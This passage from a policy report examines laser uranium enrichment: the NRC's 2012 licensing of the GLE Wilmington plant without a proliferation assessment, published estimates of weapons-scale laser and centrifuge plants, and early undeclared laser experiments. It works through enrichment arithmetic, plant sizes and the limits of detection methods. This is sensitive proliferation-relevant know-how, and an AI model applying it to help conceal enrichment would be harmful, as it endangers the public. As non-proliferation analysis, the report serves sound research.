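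Industry supporters also objected that proliferation reviews would harm the US nuclear industry. Slakey and Cohen answered in July 2010 that careful reviews would help nuclear power to expand. In March they had written that a review would be a barrier and that they hoped it would "discourage commercial research and development" on enrichment. The two statements are compatible if nuclear power has little need of lasers. Slakey and Cohen believed this because capital costs and regulation matter far more to its growth. But GLE had no reason to be reassured, since they hoped to discourage its research.

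### A regulator unsure of its remit

GE-Hitachi did not challenge Slakey and Cohen's conclusions when reporters asked about them. Its representatives said that proliferation was not the NRC's business and cited a 2005 case in which the agency had declined to consider the subject for another enrichment plant.

Slakey and Cohen thought this misread the law. The 2005 decision relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires the NRC to consider effects on the US environment. A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, bars the agency from licensing a plant that would be "inimical to the common defense and security". They argued that technology that helped other governments hide enrichment plants would fit that description, and no earlier ruling had settled whether the NRC must consider that risk.

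Gregory Jaczko, then the NRC's chairman, was more sympathetic to the critics than his agency's official position. *NRC chairman says SILEX needs a careful look* (2010) reported in April that he thought the technology deserved closer examination. In a July speech, he acknowledged that its "smaller footprint and lower energy needs" had caused concern, according to HuffPost's *New Peaceful Nuclear Technology and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. He also told the Christian Science Monitor that the NRC had the authority to evaluate a plant's proliferation risk.

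That same month, however, the NRC's spokesman, David McIntyre, told Global Security Newswire that no statute required a separate assessment and that the ordinary licence review already protected the technology. He suggested that if people worried that other countries would follow the American example, Congress or the State Department should look into it. The NRC had not asked any other agency to do so, and McIntyre saw no need for the NRC to have staff who could do the work. Acton thought this was close to a contradiction, and asked how the NRC could judge without qualified staff that its rules on protecting information and material were enough to serve US non-proliferation goals.

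### The physicists' petition

In November 2010 Slakey filed a petition for the APS, the professional body that employed him, asking the NRC to change its requirements for every future enrichment plant and for every reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. The proposed one-sentence rule would have made each applicant include an assessment of the proliferation risks that building and running its plant might pose. The APS wanted a general rule and had taken no position on SILEX itself.

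The petition's main complaint was that the NRC dealt with proliferation in scattered parts of an application and never put them together. Slakey's examples of questions that could go unanswered as a result were whether someone could easily alter the design to divert nuclear material, whether someone could build and run such a plant without detection, and whether the plant needs unusual components whose purchase would reveal the project. The last two questions concern signatures, and the company's side had a partial answer on purchases. According to a view reported in The National Interest, much SILEX equipment may be custom-made, so an order for it would be a red flag to the supplier.

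The NRC received responses from 2,389 people and groups. Most were identical emails in support of the petition. Another 50 letters supported it, and two opposed it.

GLE had commissioned an outside review of its technology, which Slakey cited as evidence that the rule was practical. According to the petition, the review had revealed no secrets, caused no delay and added little cost. GLE never published the review, saying that it contained proprietary information, and never submitted it to the NRC. Acton told Physics Today that three of its seven pages were biographies of the reviewers. Ruth Ravitz Smith, who handled government relations for GLE, said the reviewers had concluded that a commercial SILEX plant would pose no greater risk than a centrifuge plant. She added that the company had judged the technology to be well beyond the reach of countries that aspire to nuclear weapons.

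Acton objected that a proper review would have to consider a laser plant much smaller than Wilmington's. Khan's plant in Pakistan had 3,000 centrifuges and was less than a hundredth of the size of today's commercial plants, yet it led to a bomb. The review also exposed a weakness in the petition, because under the proposed rule a company with money at stake would have written the first draft of every assessment.

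### The licence

The NRC went ahead with licensing while the petition was pending. It had already allowed GLE to build its test loop at Wilmington in May 2008. In January 2010 it invited anyone affected to request a hearing on the full-scale plant, and it received no requests, according to NRC (2012). Critics wrote letters instead. A group of scientists and other experts had asked the NRC in September 2009 to make proliferation an explicit factor in its decision, in a letter that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation led with other organisations. Members of a House of Representatives caucus on nuclear security wrote in June 2010. In September 2012, as the decision approached, 19 non-proliferation specialists wrote again, according to Energy Daily's *Nuclear Proliferation Risks Of Laser Enrichment Require Fuller NRC Review* (2012). The NRC could set letters aside, whereas a hearing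 request might have obliged its judges to rule on the argument about the Atomic Energy Act, although the 2005 case suggests they would have rejected it.

The NRC staff finished its environmental and safety reviews in February 2012. The *Safety Evaluation Report for the General Electric-Hitachi Global Laser Enrichment LLC* (2012) covers accidents, radiation, fire, the company's finances, security for nuclear material and classified matter, and uranium accounting. The staff found that the plant would not pose an undue risk to workers or the public. The review did not consider how the plant might affect enrichment in other countries.

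Scott Kemp, who wrote the 2014 study of centrifuges, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that July for delaying the licence. *A Watershed Moment for Proliferation* (Loehrke and Cochran, 2012) quoted his warning that "sensitive information will leak, and more states will become interested in SILEX." He counted at least 27 countries that had already dabbled in laser enrichment, including Iran and North Korea, and feared that it could become "America's proliferation Fukushima", according to *US nuclear commission authorizes laser enrichment* (2012).

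Despite his strong language, Kemp proposed only that the NRC put the licence on hold while someone studied whether the benefits outweighed the risks, since GLE still had years of development ahead. His later work on centrifuges somewhat weakens the case for alarm. If most governments can already build centrifuges that are hard to find, a laser process that is harder to master adds less danger than it would if they could not enrich uranium.

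In July, three administrative judges held the hearing that the law requires for enrichment plants. They authorised the licence on 19 September, and the NRC issued it on 25 September. It allowed GLE to build a plant with a capacity of 6 million SWU a year, according to World Nuclear News, and to enrich uranium to at most 8 percent. That capacity is enough for about 43 large reactors, at 140,000 SWU per reactor.

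Acton told Scientific American that the decision was "a tremendous failure of process", because the government had licensed a significant new technology without a comprehensive proliferation assessment at any stage. Physicians for Social Responsibility, a US campaign group, had written to the NRC on 29 August asking for one before the decision. Macfarlane (2012), who had by then replaced Jaczko as chairman, replied on 2 October that the NRC had issued the licence and its staff was still reviewing the petition.

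### The NRC's reasons

The NRC published its refusal on 6 June 2013 in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities*. The first of several reasons it gave was that a company's assessment would give the NRC little useful information, because companies have no access to intelligence on which governments or groups are trying to obtain enrichment technology.

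GLE's seven-page review gives this objection some support. But intelligence mostly concerns who might want a laser plant, while the petition's examples were about whether someone could alter the plant, hide it or build it without purchases that would reveal it. The owner of a design should be able to answer much of that. The petition had also suggested that NRC staff could review each assessment with other federal agencies, which would have brought in the intelligence that the company lacked. The objection is a reason not to rely on the applicant alone, but a weak reason to have no assessment at all.

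The NRC also argued that the government had already assessed SILEX. When the United States and Australia negotiated their 1999 agreement, the State Department prepared a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, with the NRC's participation. US law requires such a statement for nuclear cooperation agreements, to show that the safeguards are adequate and that the partner will not use American help for weapons. That assessment is narrower than the one the petition asked for. The NRC acknowledged in the same notice that the statement "does not address the domestic licensing actions of the NRC".

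The 1999 assessment was also made when SILEX was still a laboratory process in Sydney and nobody had yet designed the Wilmington plant. It was secret, and in 2010 the State Department refused to release it or even a summary. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy understood it to have concluded that SILEX could raise significant proliferation concerns if many countries adopted it, but that the practical risk was limited because the process was unlikely to succeed commercially. The group did not name its source, so its account is uncertain. If the account is right, the government's reassurance depended on a forecast that SILEX would fail commercially, while GLE was asking for a licence because it expected to succeed.

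The law would not require even this for a process invented in the United States. For such processes, the NRC relied on the government's power to classify private research. Classification can stop a design from leaking, but it does not involve assessing how hard a foreign copy would be to find.

The NRC's third main reason was that a licensing case is the wrong place to make non-proliferation policy, which belongs to the President and Congress. When a commenter recalled that the United States had put off the commercial use of plutonium fuel in 1976 because of its effect on proliferation, the NRC replied that a president had made that decision. This division of labour is sensible, because a regulator that rejected safe plants for their influence on foreign governments would be conducting foreign policy. But it leaves a gap if those responsible for the policy do not take up the question. In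 2010 the State Department would not say whether it planned a new appraisal of laser enrichment. The executive branch may have made a classified one, but it published none before the licence.

The government had made proliferation assessments for other domestic projects. In 1995 the Department of Energy studied the proliferation effects of the National Ignition Facility, a large laser for fusion experiments at Livermore, and held a public hearing and took comments on a draft. In 1999 it assessed a plan to treat spent nuclear fuel, weighing three technical factors and four policy factors. A comparable study of SILEX was therefore feasible, and neither the company nor the NRC had to conduct it.

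The NRC responded to the complaint that nobody had considered the protections against proliferation together by describing them individually. Licensees must measure and account for their uranium, which addresses diversion. They must clear their staff and guard classified designs, and inspectors check that they do. Export controls and exchanges of information with other agencies help the government notice suspicious purchases. Each rule has a purpose, but going through them one at a time is close to what the petition had complained about. The NRC did not combine them into a single judgement about SILEX.

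### The size of the Wilmington plant

The NRC answered the question of detection more directly, saying it was not aware of any enrichment technology too small or too efficient to detect. It gave the Wilmington plant as an example. The plant would need nearly 100 acres, and its main building would cover about 600,000 square feet (56,000 square metres), with sections about 160 feet high. The plant would be only one-third to one-half smaller than a centrifuge plant of similar capacity and would use about as much energy.

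These figures undercut two of the critics' premises. Slakey and Cohen had relied on the company's claims that SILEX would need 75 percent less space and substantially less energy. The agency that examined the application found a much smaller saving in space and none in energy, though the company's claims may have covered only part of the plant, or the design may have changed. By the agency's figures, lasers would make only a modest difference to what a satellite could see at plants of equal output.

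A secret plant would not need Wilmington's output, though, because a weapons programme would need only a tiny fraction of 6 million SWU a year. Whether satellites can spot the 100-acre Wilmington site also matters little, since its address is in a public licence. Acton's objection to GLE's reviewers applies here too, because the important quantity is the size of the smallest plant that could make enough material for a bomb. The NRC published no estimate of it. One commenter had warned that even an inefficient pilot plant could pose a significant risk. The agency replied that commercial viability was not a consideration in licensing, which did not address the warning.

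The NRC also expected plants like GLE's to "emit unique environmental signatures" that others could use to identify them, but it did not describe these signatures. Ford had reported two years earlier that GE-Hitachi officials considered some of them classified, so outsiders could not check the claim. Inspectors were not yet ready to use the signatures to find plants. The IAEA had set up a division to improve its detection of hidden plants, and a Department of Energy programme included work on laser enrichment. The NRC and the department were still studying whether IAEA inspectors could inspect a laser plant meaningfully without seeing its secrets.

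### What the commissioners told their staff

The NRC's five commissioners had approved the refusal on 22 May 2013, but they conceded part of the petition's case in their instructions to the staff. *Staff Requirements* (Bavol, 2013) records that they ordered the staff to review the agency's rules periodically, to make sure the rules could meet proliferation challenges from enrichment technologies the NRC had not licensed before. They also told the staff to explain to the public how the agency looks "holistically" at non-proliferation when it reviews a licence. The explanation had to define "proliferation" and "nonproliferation", because the NRC used both words in its regulations and guidance without defining them.

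The commissioners did not think the NRC needed to review answers to the petition's questions about design and detectability. They did suggest that future applicants consider the subject when designing their plants.

The commissioners also softened the staff's draft. In the draft's conclusion, the staff had expressed confidence that other agencies would complete "all necessary proliferation assessments" well before the NRC received an application. The commissioners wrote instead that the responsible agencies would continue to assess and address proliferation risks. They kept the NRC's statement earlier in the notice that the government would already have assessed a technology's risks before licensing began.

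According to MIT's description of Kemp's later research, the NRC's chairman invited him to brief the staff on the value of a proliferation assessment. The commissioners then disagreed. Some wanted the assessment done first, while others did not want to delay the licence and impose a business risk on the company. They reached no consensus, so the NRC did no assessment. Kemp had campaigned for one, which is a reason to treat this account with some care, and the order records only the outcome.

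### An unused licence

In a broadcast transcribed on the Carnegie Endowment's website, Silex's chief executive, Michael Goldsworthy, had called the licence a milestone and described a plant that would bring in about a billion dollars in revenue. GLE said in September 2012 that it would decide over the next several months whether to build. But it put the plant on hold, according to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing*, partly because it expected pressure on the price of uranium and partly because General Electric and Hitachi planned to leave the venture.

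Market conditions thus caused the delay that Slakey and Cohen had wanted the regulator to impose. Under those conditions, delaying the licence for a year or two, as Kemp had proposed, would have cost GLE very little, though nobody could be sure of that in 2012. The critics' prediction that a commercial laser plant would draw other governments into laser enrichment remains untested, because no such plant opened.

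GLE terminated the Wilmington licence on 5 January 2021, during the transfer of ownership, according to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)*. The company's new owners kept the test loop running at Wilmington and in June 2025 applied for a licence to build a different plant at Paducah, Kentucky.

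## How small a weapons-scale plant could be: two published estimates

The NRC licensed the Wilmington plant without estimating how small a laser plant could be and still make enough uranium for a bomb each year. Ryan Snyder modelled a laser plant of about that output in 2016, and Scott Kemp described a centrifuge plant of similar output in his 2014 study of centrifuge programmes. Neither measured a working plant, but comparing their figures shows roughly how much harder a laser plant would be to find than the centrifuge plants many governments could already build.

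### Snyder's laser plant

Snyder (2016), in *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology*, modelled a plant that uses condensation repression. He worked out what the plant would need to reach weapon grade, including the minimum laser performance, and from this estimated its floor area, electricity use and the skills its builders would need. He treated SILEX as one possible example of the method and did not have GLE's design data.

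In *Proliferation Risks of Laser Enrichment of Uranium*, a set of slides for a talk, Snyder (2021) estimated that a laser plant with a floor of 20 by 15 metres (300 square metres) would make 32.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent each year. It would do 9,000 SWU a year and use less than 10 kWh per SWU. Snyder's figure for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company that makes some of the best centrifuges, was 50 kWh per SWU.

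Snyder's 32.5 kg contains about 29 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than the IAEA's benchmark for one weapon. The agency calls 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, Acton notes that some experts consider this benchmark too high, because even a fairly unsophisticated government could design a first weapon that uses less. If they are right, a plant smaller than Snyder's could supply one bomb a year.

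NTI describes the modelled plant as smaller than a basketball court and contrasts it with commercial centrifuge plants, which often cover tens of thousands of square metres. The comparison exaggerates the effect of lasers, because the modelled plant makes one bomb's worth of uranium while the commercial plants fuel many reactors. A centrifuge plant that made only 32.5 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year would be small too.

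Snyder assumed a separation factor of 2, the bottom of the range that Silex Systems claims. A higher factor would reduce both the floor area and the power, so the assumption is cautious if the company's claims are right. It may be optimistic if CSIS is right that each pass brings only a modest gain. The model also needs lasers that meet Snyder's minimum requirements. Real lasers could fall far short of these, as John Lyman's visit to Silex in 2005 showed, when most of the gas went past the lasers untreated.

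GLE planned to do 6 million SWU a year at Wilmington in a main building of 56,000 square metres, or about 107 SWU per square metre. Snyder's plant would need to do only 30 SWU per square metre, so its floor area looks plausible, although GLE never built the Wilmington plant and a small plant may use its space less efficiently than a large one.

The electricity figure is less certain because it depends on an assumption about how far the laser light travels through the gas. Snyder's slides describe the method as more energy-efficient "for imagined designs". The NRC, which had GLE's application, expected the Wilmington plant to use about as much energy as a centrifuge plant. One possible reason for the difference is that a real plant also uses energy to pump and cool gas and run its buildings.

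In 2021 Snyder thought that if any part of the method is difficult, it is likely to be drawing off the enriched gas and processing it between stages on the way to high enrichment. The floor plan of 300 square metres assumes this problem is solved. Real equipment might take more room, or stages that work well individually might not work well together.

Snyder also warned against using GLE's success or failure to judge whether the method could work for weapons. A commercial plant has to sell enrichment at a competitive price, while a government that wants one bomb a year can ignore the price, so GLE could fail in the market without showing that a weapons-scale plant is impractical. Its success would not settle the question either, because few governments have GLE's engineers or decades of experience. He did expect a commercial plant to spread the technology by encouraging research elsewhere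 and by moving people, knowledge and equipment through channels that are hard to monitor.

By 2021 Snyder considered his 2016 paper "fairly limited" and said he would now focus on the underlying physics, which a growing number of technologies can use. Scientists already study condensation repression for other reasons, such as separating boron isotopes for a cancer treatment, so a country could build up some of the necessary skills without an enrichment programme. Snyder contrasted this with centrifuges.

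The International Panel on Fissile Materials called Snyder's work a preliminary assessment and said it showed the need for a formal public assessment based on actual design information. CSIS made a similar request after GLE's 2025 demonstration and complained that much of the debate still relied on outdated analyses of earlier laser experiments. A model built on public physics remains outsiders' main source for the size of a small laser plant.

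### Kemp's centrifuge plant

Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, reproduces Kemp's estimate, which is only a few sentences long. Kemp wrote that by the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. He contrasted it with the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which covered forty-four acres and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

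Kemp used the cafeteria as an illustration, without giving a floor plan. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that technology had once been a barrier to building centrifuges, but that this barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering and manufacturing tools came to exceed what a centrifuge requires.

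Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, had reached a similar view of small centrifuge plants in a formerly secret report from February 1960, which is included in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). Its analysts thought a secret plant for a small number of weapons would not be too difficult to build. It would need only a building "of modest dimensions" and would be hard to detect, especially in an industrial country. They estimated that a highly industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years to start producing highly enriched uranium, and a country such as Israel or Brazil about six and a half. The least industrial countries would need about eight years and foreign help, and would struggle to keep the plant completely secret.

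Some of these forecasts were too optimistic about speed. In 1964 Union Carbide raised the estimate for the most industrial countries to eight years, or five if they knew something of American progress. The 1960 analysts had also found no sign that anyone had successfully run even two connected centrifuges, a problem much like the one Snyder expects with lasers. According to Kemp's history of the project, a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people soon solved that problem, learning to make every component and running a connected group of machines within 15 months. But the team had the backing of a large industrial company and started from a proven design that Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist, had helped to develop in the Soviet Union. Its success shows how quickly skilled engineers could copy a centrifuge, which is easier than inventing one.

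Accounts of Kemp's study differ slightly on how many countries developed centrifuges without much help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, Britain's ambassador to the IAEA from 2001 to 2006, says that 13 of 20 countries built enrichment plants without outside help. By either count, most of the countries did it largely alone, but both counts leave out any country that gave up before its programme became large enough for historians to notice.

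Kemp thinks the remaining difficulty is organisational, because a government has to know how to run a research and development programme. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose own institutions held them back. Export controls can make such weaknesses worse and force other countries to spend time developing and debugging their own machines. Kemp would also keep controls because they slow the spread of high-performance centrifuges and limit non-centrifuge routes to a bomb. Laser enrichment is one of those routes, so his argument that technology controls have failed does not apply to it in the same way.

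Kemp's estimate of $20 million covers a plant but not the development needed before one can be built. Acton thinks that developing the technology to enrich uranium on a meaningful scale would probably cost at least a few hundred million dollars, even with stolen designs and parts. Both could be right, but Acton's figure probably matters more for detection, because a country starting from nothing would need years of tests, a larger staff and many more purchases before it could install a plant.

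### The power comparison

Snyder's 9,000 SWU is more than the usual calculation gives for 32.5 kg of weapon-grade uranium. With natural uranium as feed and 0.3 percent uranium-235 left in the tails, each kilogram of product takes 218.25 kg of feed and leaves 217.25 kg of tails. The formula for separative work then gives

1.758 + 217.25 × 5.771 − 218.25 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU per kilogram

or about 6,300 SWU for 32.5 kg.

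The likely explanation is that Snyder assumed a lower tails level. *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (Kemp, 2008) calculates that making 25 kg of 90 percent uranium takes 4,700 SWU with 0.32 percent tails and 7,000 SWU with 0.11 percent tails. The second figure is 280 SWU per kilogram, or 9,100 SWU for 32.5 kg. Snyder's total therefore fits tails of about 0.12 percent. His slides do not state a tails level, so this is an inference, but it shows that 9,000 SWU can be explained without unusual physics or large hidden losses.

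A plant's average power is its yearly electricity use divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. The table uses Snyder's 9,000 SWU for all three methods and assumes that each plant runs continuously.

| Method | Electricity per SWU | Electricity per year | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,400 kWh | 21.6 million kWh | about 2,500 kW |
| Modern centrifuge | 50 kWh | 450,000 kWh | 51 kW |
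| Snyder's laser model | 10 kWh (upper limit) | 90,000 kWh | 10 kW |

With the lower figure of 6,300 SWU, every number in the last two columns would fall by 30 percent, and the ratios would stay the same.

Replacing diffusion with centrifuges cuts the power by a factor of 48, or about 2,400 kW. Replacing centrifuges with lasers cuts it by another factor of five, from 51 kW to 10 kW, which is less than 2 percent of the total reduction from diffusion to lasers. That fivefold saving is large for a company that pays the electricity bill, but a 51 kW plant is already about as hard to detect by its power line or warm roof as a 10 kW one.

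The diffusion figure makes the change look smaller than it was in practice, because it applies the efficiency of huge plants such as Paducah to a plant with less than a five-hundredth of Paducah's output. In 1960, Union Carbide's analysts expected a diffusion plant to need hundreds of megawatts, perhaps thousands, compared with four megawatts for a small centrifuge plant.

A government's first centrifuges would also be less efficient than Urenco's. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) models a plant with 1,000 machines of an older type and estimates its power at about 200 kW. Using lasers instead would save about 190 kW rather than 41 kW, still less than a tenth of the saving from replacing diffusion with modern centrifuges. Union Carbide's analysts had called a centrifuge plant hard to detect even when they expected it to draw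 four megawatts. If they were right, cutting the power of a 200 kW plant would make it only slightly harder to detect.

Slakey and Cohen's argument that lasers would make plants harder to find by cutting their energy use is therefore weak at this scale, even if lasers save as much energy as Snyder estimates.

### Floor space, machines and purchases

Power use is only one signature, and people who worry about laser enrichment can reply that lasers would also change the building's size, the number of machines and the purchases that might reveal a project.

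Most of the reduction in floor area also came before lasers. Bernstein, who studied thermal satellite images of enrichment plants, found that a centrifuge plant has about a tenth of the roof area of a diffusion plant with the same capacity. The NRC expected the Wilmington laser plant to be one-third to one-half smaller than an equivalent centrifuge plant.

The floor space a small laser plant saves depends on which centrifuges it replaces. Habib estimates about 500 square metres for 1,000 older machines. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, gives about 32,000 square feet (3,000 square metres) for the roughly 3,000 machines that Iran meant to install at Fordow, the plant near Qom. Snyder's laser plant would need 300 square metres, a tenth of that. But the best centrifuges might need less space than his plant. The NRC's comparison gives 54 to 71 SWU per square metre for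 a commercial centrifuge plant, so 9,000 SWU would fit in about 130 to 170 square metres if plants scaled down evenly. Snyder was unsure about this too. He wrote in his slides that lasers need less space than most centrifuge designs, then added "URENCO?" in brackets.

A country new to enrichment would not have Urenco's machines, so a laser plant would probably save it a good deal of space. That saving would matter less to a satellite analyst than one might expect from the numbers. Kemp wrote in 2008 that centrifuge plants have no features that distinguish them from other industrial buildings in overhead images. An analyst would find many buildings of both 300 and 3,000 square metres on a country's industrial estates.

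The number of machines may matter more. Khan's plant in Pakistan and Iran's at Fordow were each designed for about 3,000 centrifuges. A country has to make and test each one and replace it when it breaks, which takes workshops, materials and staff. If a weapons-scale SILEX plant cut the number of machines as sharply as Livermore expected AVLIS to, the project would need far fewer parts and perhaps fewer people. But Snyder's slides don't say how many machines his plant would have, and a process with the low throughput that Lyman criticised would need a lot of them.

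NTI points out that fewer stages could also shorten the time a country needs to turn its uranium into weapons material. That would give inspectors less time to act on any evidence they found.

CSIS also notes that centrifuge programmes depend on special materials that governments control tightly, whereas lasers and precision optics have many civilian uses, so an export official can learn less from an order for a laser than from one for centrifuge materials. CSIS therefore wants governments to control the relevant lasers, optics and software explicitly. NTI expects high-powered lasers to remain hard for many states to obtain, and the builders of a real plant might need custom equipment that would stand out more than standard components.

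But Kemp's 2014 study weakens the contrast, because the basic centrifuges that he thinks nearly all states could build need no export-controlled materials. If he is right, a country could already avoid the most revealing purchases by choosing an older design, though it would need more machines. Lasers would then weaken export controls mainly by giving countries an alternative to the better centrifuges, and only if a country could build the laser process without a supplier recognising its purpose.

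### Uranium that no method can save

Efficient machines cannot create uranium-235, so every method needs enough feed to supply what ends up in the product. For Snyder's output, with 0.3 percent in the tails, the feed is

F = 32.5 × (90 − 0.3) / (0.711 − 0.3) ≈ 7,100 kg

of natural uranium a year. The energy used per SWU does not appear in this sum, which is the same for diffusion, centrifuges and lasers.

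If separative work is cheap, a plant can strip more uranium-235 from the tails and use less feed. At the 0.12 percent tails assay that fits Snyder's 9,000 SWU, the feed falls to about 4.9 tonnes. Even a plant that left no uranium-235 in its tails would need 4.1 tonnes, because the 32.5 kg of product contains 29.25 kg of uranium-235 and natural uranium contains only 0.711 percent.

A country that starts with uranium it has already enriched needs much less feed. Making 32.5 kg of weapon-grade uranium takes about 700 kg of reactor fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, with the same 0.3 percent tails. Most of the enrichment work has already been done, so the plant could also be smaller. But reactor fuel is normally under safeguards, and a missing 700 kg should show up in the accounts.

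These quantities are easy to overlook in a large fuel industry. Seven tonnes is about 3 percent of the natural uranium that one large reactor uses in a year. Converted to UF6, it weighs about 10.5 tonnes, which is less than the 12 tonnes that a standard transport cylinder holds. Acton explains that measurements of uranium are never exact and that inspectors in most states can check only a sample of the declared material, so they have statistical rather than absolute confidence that none is missing.

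A plant that uses UF6 also depends on someone converting uranium into that compound. Kemp argued in 2008 that inspectors looking for hidden enrichment might do better to look for hidden conversion plants. If the IAEA tracked all UF6 production and imports, a secret enrichment plant would need black-market UF6 or its own conversion plant, and finding an undeclared conversion plant would strongly suggest that enrichment was going on somewhere. The argument applies to SILEX as well as centrifuges, but not to AVLIS, which doesn't use UF6.

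### Radio signals and airborne traces

Habib estimated how far away an observer could detect the weak radio waves given off by the electric motors that spin centrifuges. He compared the strength of these waves with background noise and concluded that a plant with 1,000 machines should be detectable from 0.5 to 3 kilometres away if nothing blocks the signal. That could help inspectors who already suspect a particular site, but it would be of little use for searching a country, because a detector with a range of 3 kilometres covers only about 28 square kilometres.

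A SILEX-type laser plant would have no centrifuge motors and so would not produce this signal. According to *Uranium Signatures*, a page on the defence website GlobalSecurity.org, pulsed lasers give off electromagnetic signals of their own that might be detectable. Nobody has published an estimate, comparable to Habib's, of the range at which these signals could be detected.

Kemp's 2008 study of conversion plants gave a much longer detection range. UF6 that leaks into the air reacts with water vapour to form fine particles of uranyl fluoride, which would point to UF6 because it does not occur naturally. Testing the air for uranium itself would not work well, because ordinary dust contains uranium and a conversion plant does not change the mix of isotopes.

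Kemp considered a conversion plant that supplied enough feed for 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. He took its leak rate from an American plant of the 1960s, which lost about 0.24 grams of uranium per kilogram processed. At that rate, his plant would routinely leak about 10 grams of UF6 a day. He then used a computer model and weather records for central Texas in January 2003 to follow the resulting uranyl fluoride particles downwind. At 200 to 300 kilometres, they would make up about one part per billion of the dust in typical city air. Many laboratory methods can measure other substances at that level, but Kemp could not identify one that would certainly work for uranyl fluoride in such samples.

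His conclusion depended on the real leak rate being close to his estimate, no other conversion plant in the region emitting particles, and someone developing a sensitive enough test. The leak rate was still a weakness two years later, when Kemp (2010) reported in *Source Terms for Routine UF6 Emissions* that nobody had published measured rates for conversion or centrifuge plants. Large accidents would be much easier to detect, but inspectors cannot count on one.

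Better enrichment could shrink this signal too. Kemp assumed a country with little enrichment capacity and plenty of uranium, which would leave more uranium-235 in its tails and convert 12.5 tonnes of natural uranium a year. A laser plant with Snyder's output and low tails would need about 5 tonnes a year, even though it would make more weapon-grade uranium than Kemp's example. At the same leak rate, its conversion plant would release about 40 percent as much UF6. A modern conversion plant might also leak less than one from the 1960s.

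Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, reviewed the field and found that nobody had deployed a robust detection system. He blamed high costs, limited detectors, uncertainty about the signals and easy countermeasures. He thought more research could improve the odds of finding covert programmes, but expected long-term verification to rely on other methods. In MIT News' *Explained*, he proposed placing cheap sensors around a country, like small weather stations. If one detected uranyl fluoride, analysts would use weather data to trace it, ideally to a few buildings that inspectors could ask to visit.

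Such a network does not exist, and Kemp said that the most powerful insights into Iran's nuclear programme came from traditional intelligence rather than inspections. In his view, enrichment takes people and time, which gives informants and spies a chance to find it. That chance has also become smaller, since his cafeteria plant would need a few dozen people, compared with thousands at K-25. Neither he nor Snyder estimates how many people a laser plant would need.

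## Undeclared laser enrichment in Iraq, South Korea and Iran

Snyder and Kemp both estimated the size of hypothetical plants, but Iraq, South Korea and Iran experimented with laser enrichment without telling the IAEA. Their cases show how long such work can go unnoticed and what reveals it. All three countries used the older methods, AVLIS and MLIS, and none got further than a pilot plant.

### Iraq's side project

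Iraq began its laser work in 1981 at the prompting of the vice president of its atomic energy commission. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had committed significant resources to the work. The AVLIS researchers could not confirm that they had separated any uranium. The MLIS researchers enriched sulphur but could not get repeatable results with uranium. Falah Hamza, who led the work, then reviewed the field and concluded that Iraq had neither the industrial base for laser enrichment nor the means to buy the equipment. The work stopped in 1988.

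Details of it emerged through the inspections Iraq had to accept after losing the 1991 Gulf War. The inspectors found a secret nuclear programme much larger than they had expected. Davis and Kay (1992) estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that its calutron factory had put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from enough material for a bomb. Lasers were a minor part of the programme. After its 26th inspection, the IAEA concluded that Iraq's skills, equipment and infrastructure were "totally inadequate" for any meaningful laser enrichment. According to a summary of findings on the Acronym Institute's website, all of Iraq's own processes together produced no more than a few grams of weapons-usable material.

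The Iraqi case gives critics of laser enrichment less support than it seems to, because outsiders also missed Iraq's much larger calutron plants. Iraq left those plants out of its postwar declaration of April 1991, according to an IAEA account on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website.

Iraq's laser scientists kept working on other projects after 1991, which made it hard to rule out a revival of enrichment work. In 1992 Hamza asked for more money, arguing that powerful lasers could serve air defence as well as enrichment. Some of his old team later built a type of laser that can be used in enrichment and showed it to the minister for military industry in July 2002. The scientist in charge told the Survey Group that the minister had expressly forbidden enrichment work. In January 2003 papers on lasers, including their use in enrichment, were found in the home of an Iraqi scientist.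 The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, records that the IAEA found nothing in them to change its earlier conclusions.

The Survey Group found no evidence of a renewed programme. It had far better access than inspectors normally get, including interviews with the scientists and captured documents, but could not find the laser, which looters had taken.

### South Korea's 200 milligrams

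South Korea's experiments were smaller than Iraq's but technically much more successful. In early 2000, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, a state laboratory in Daejeon, used AVLIS to enrich uranium. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), about 14 scientists took part, using 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal and collecting 200 milligrams of product enriched to an average of 10.2 percent uranium-235 and a maximum of 77 percent.

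If the scientists reached that average in one pass, their separation factor was about 16, towards the top of the range that GLE claims for SILEX. The product contained only about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a thousandth of what was in the metal they started with. The IAEA's benchmark for one weapon is 25 kg, more than a million times as much. A high separation factor is therefore weak evidence that a process can make useful amounts.

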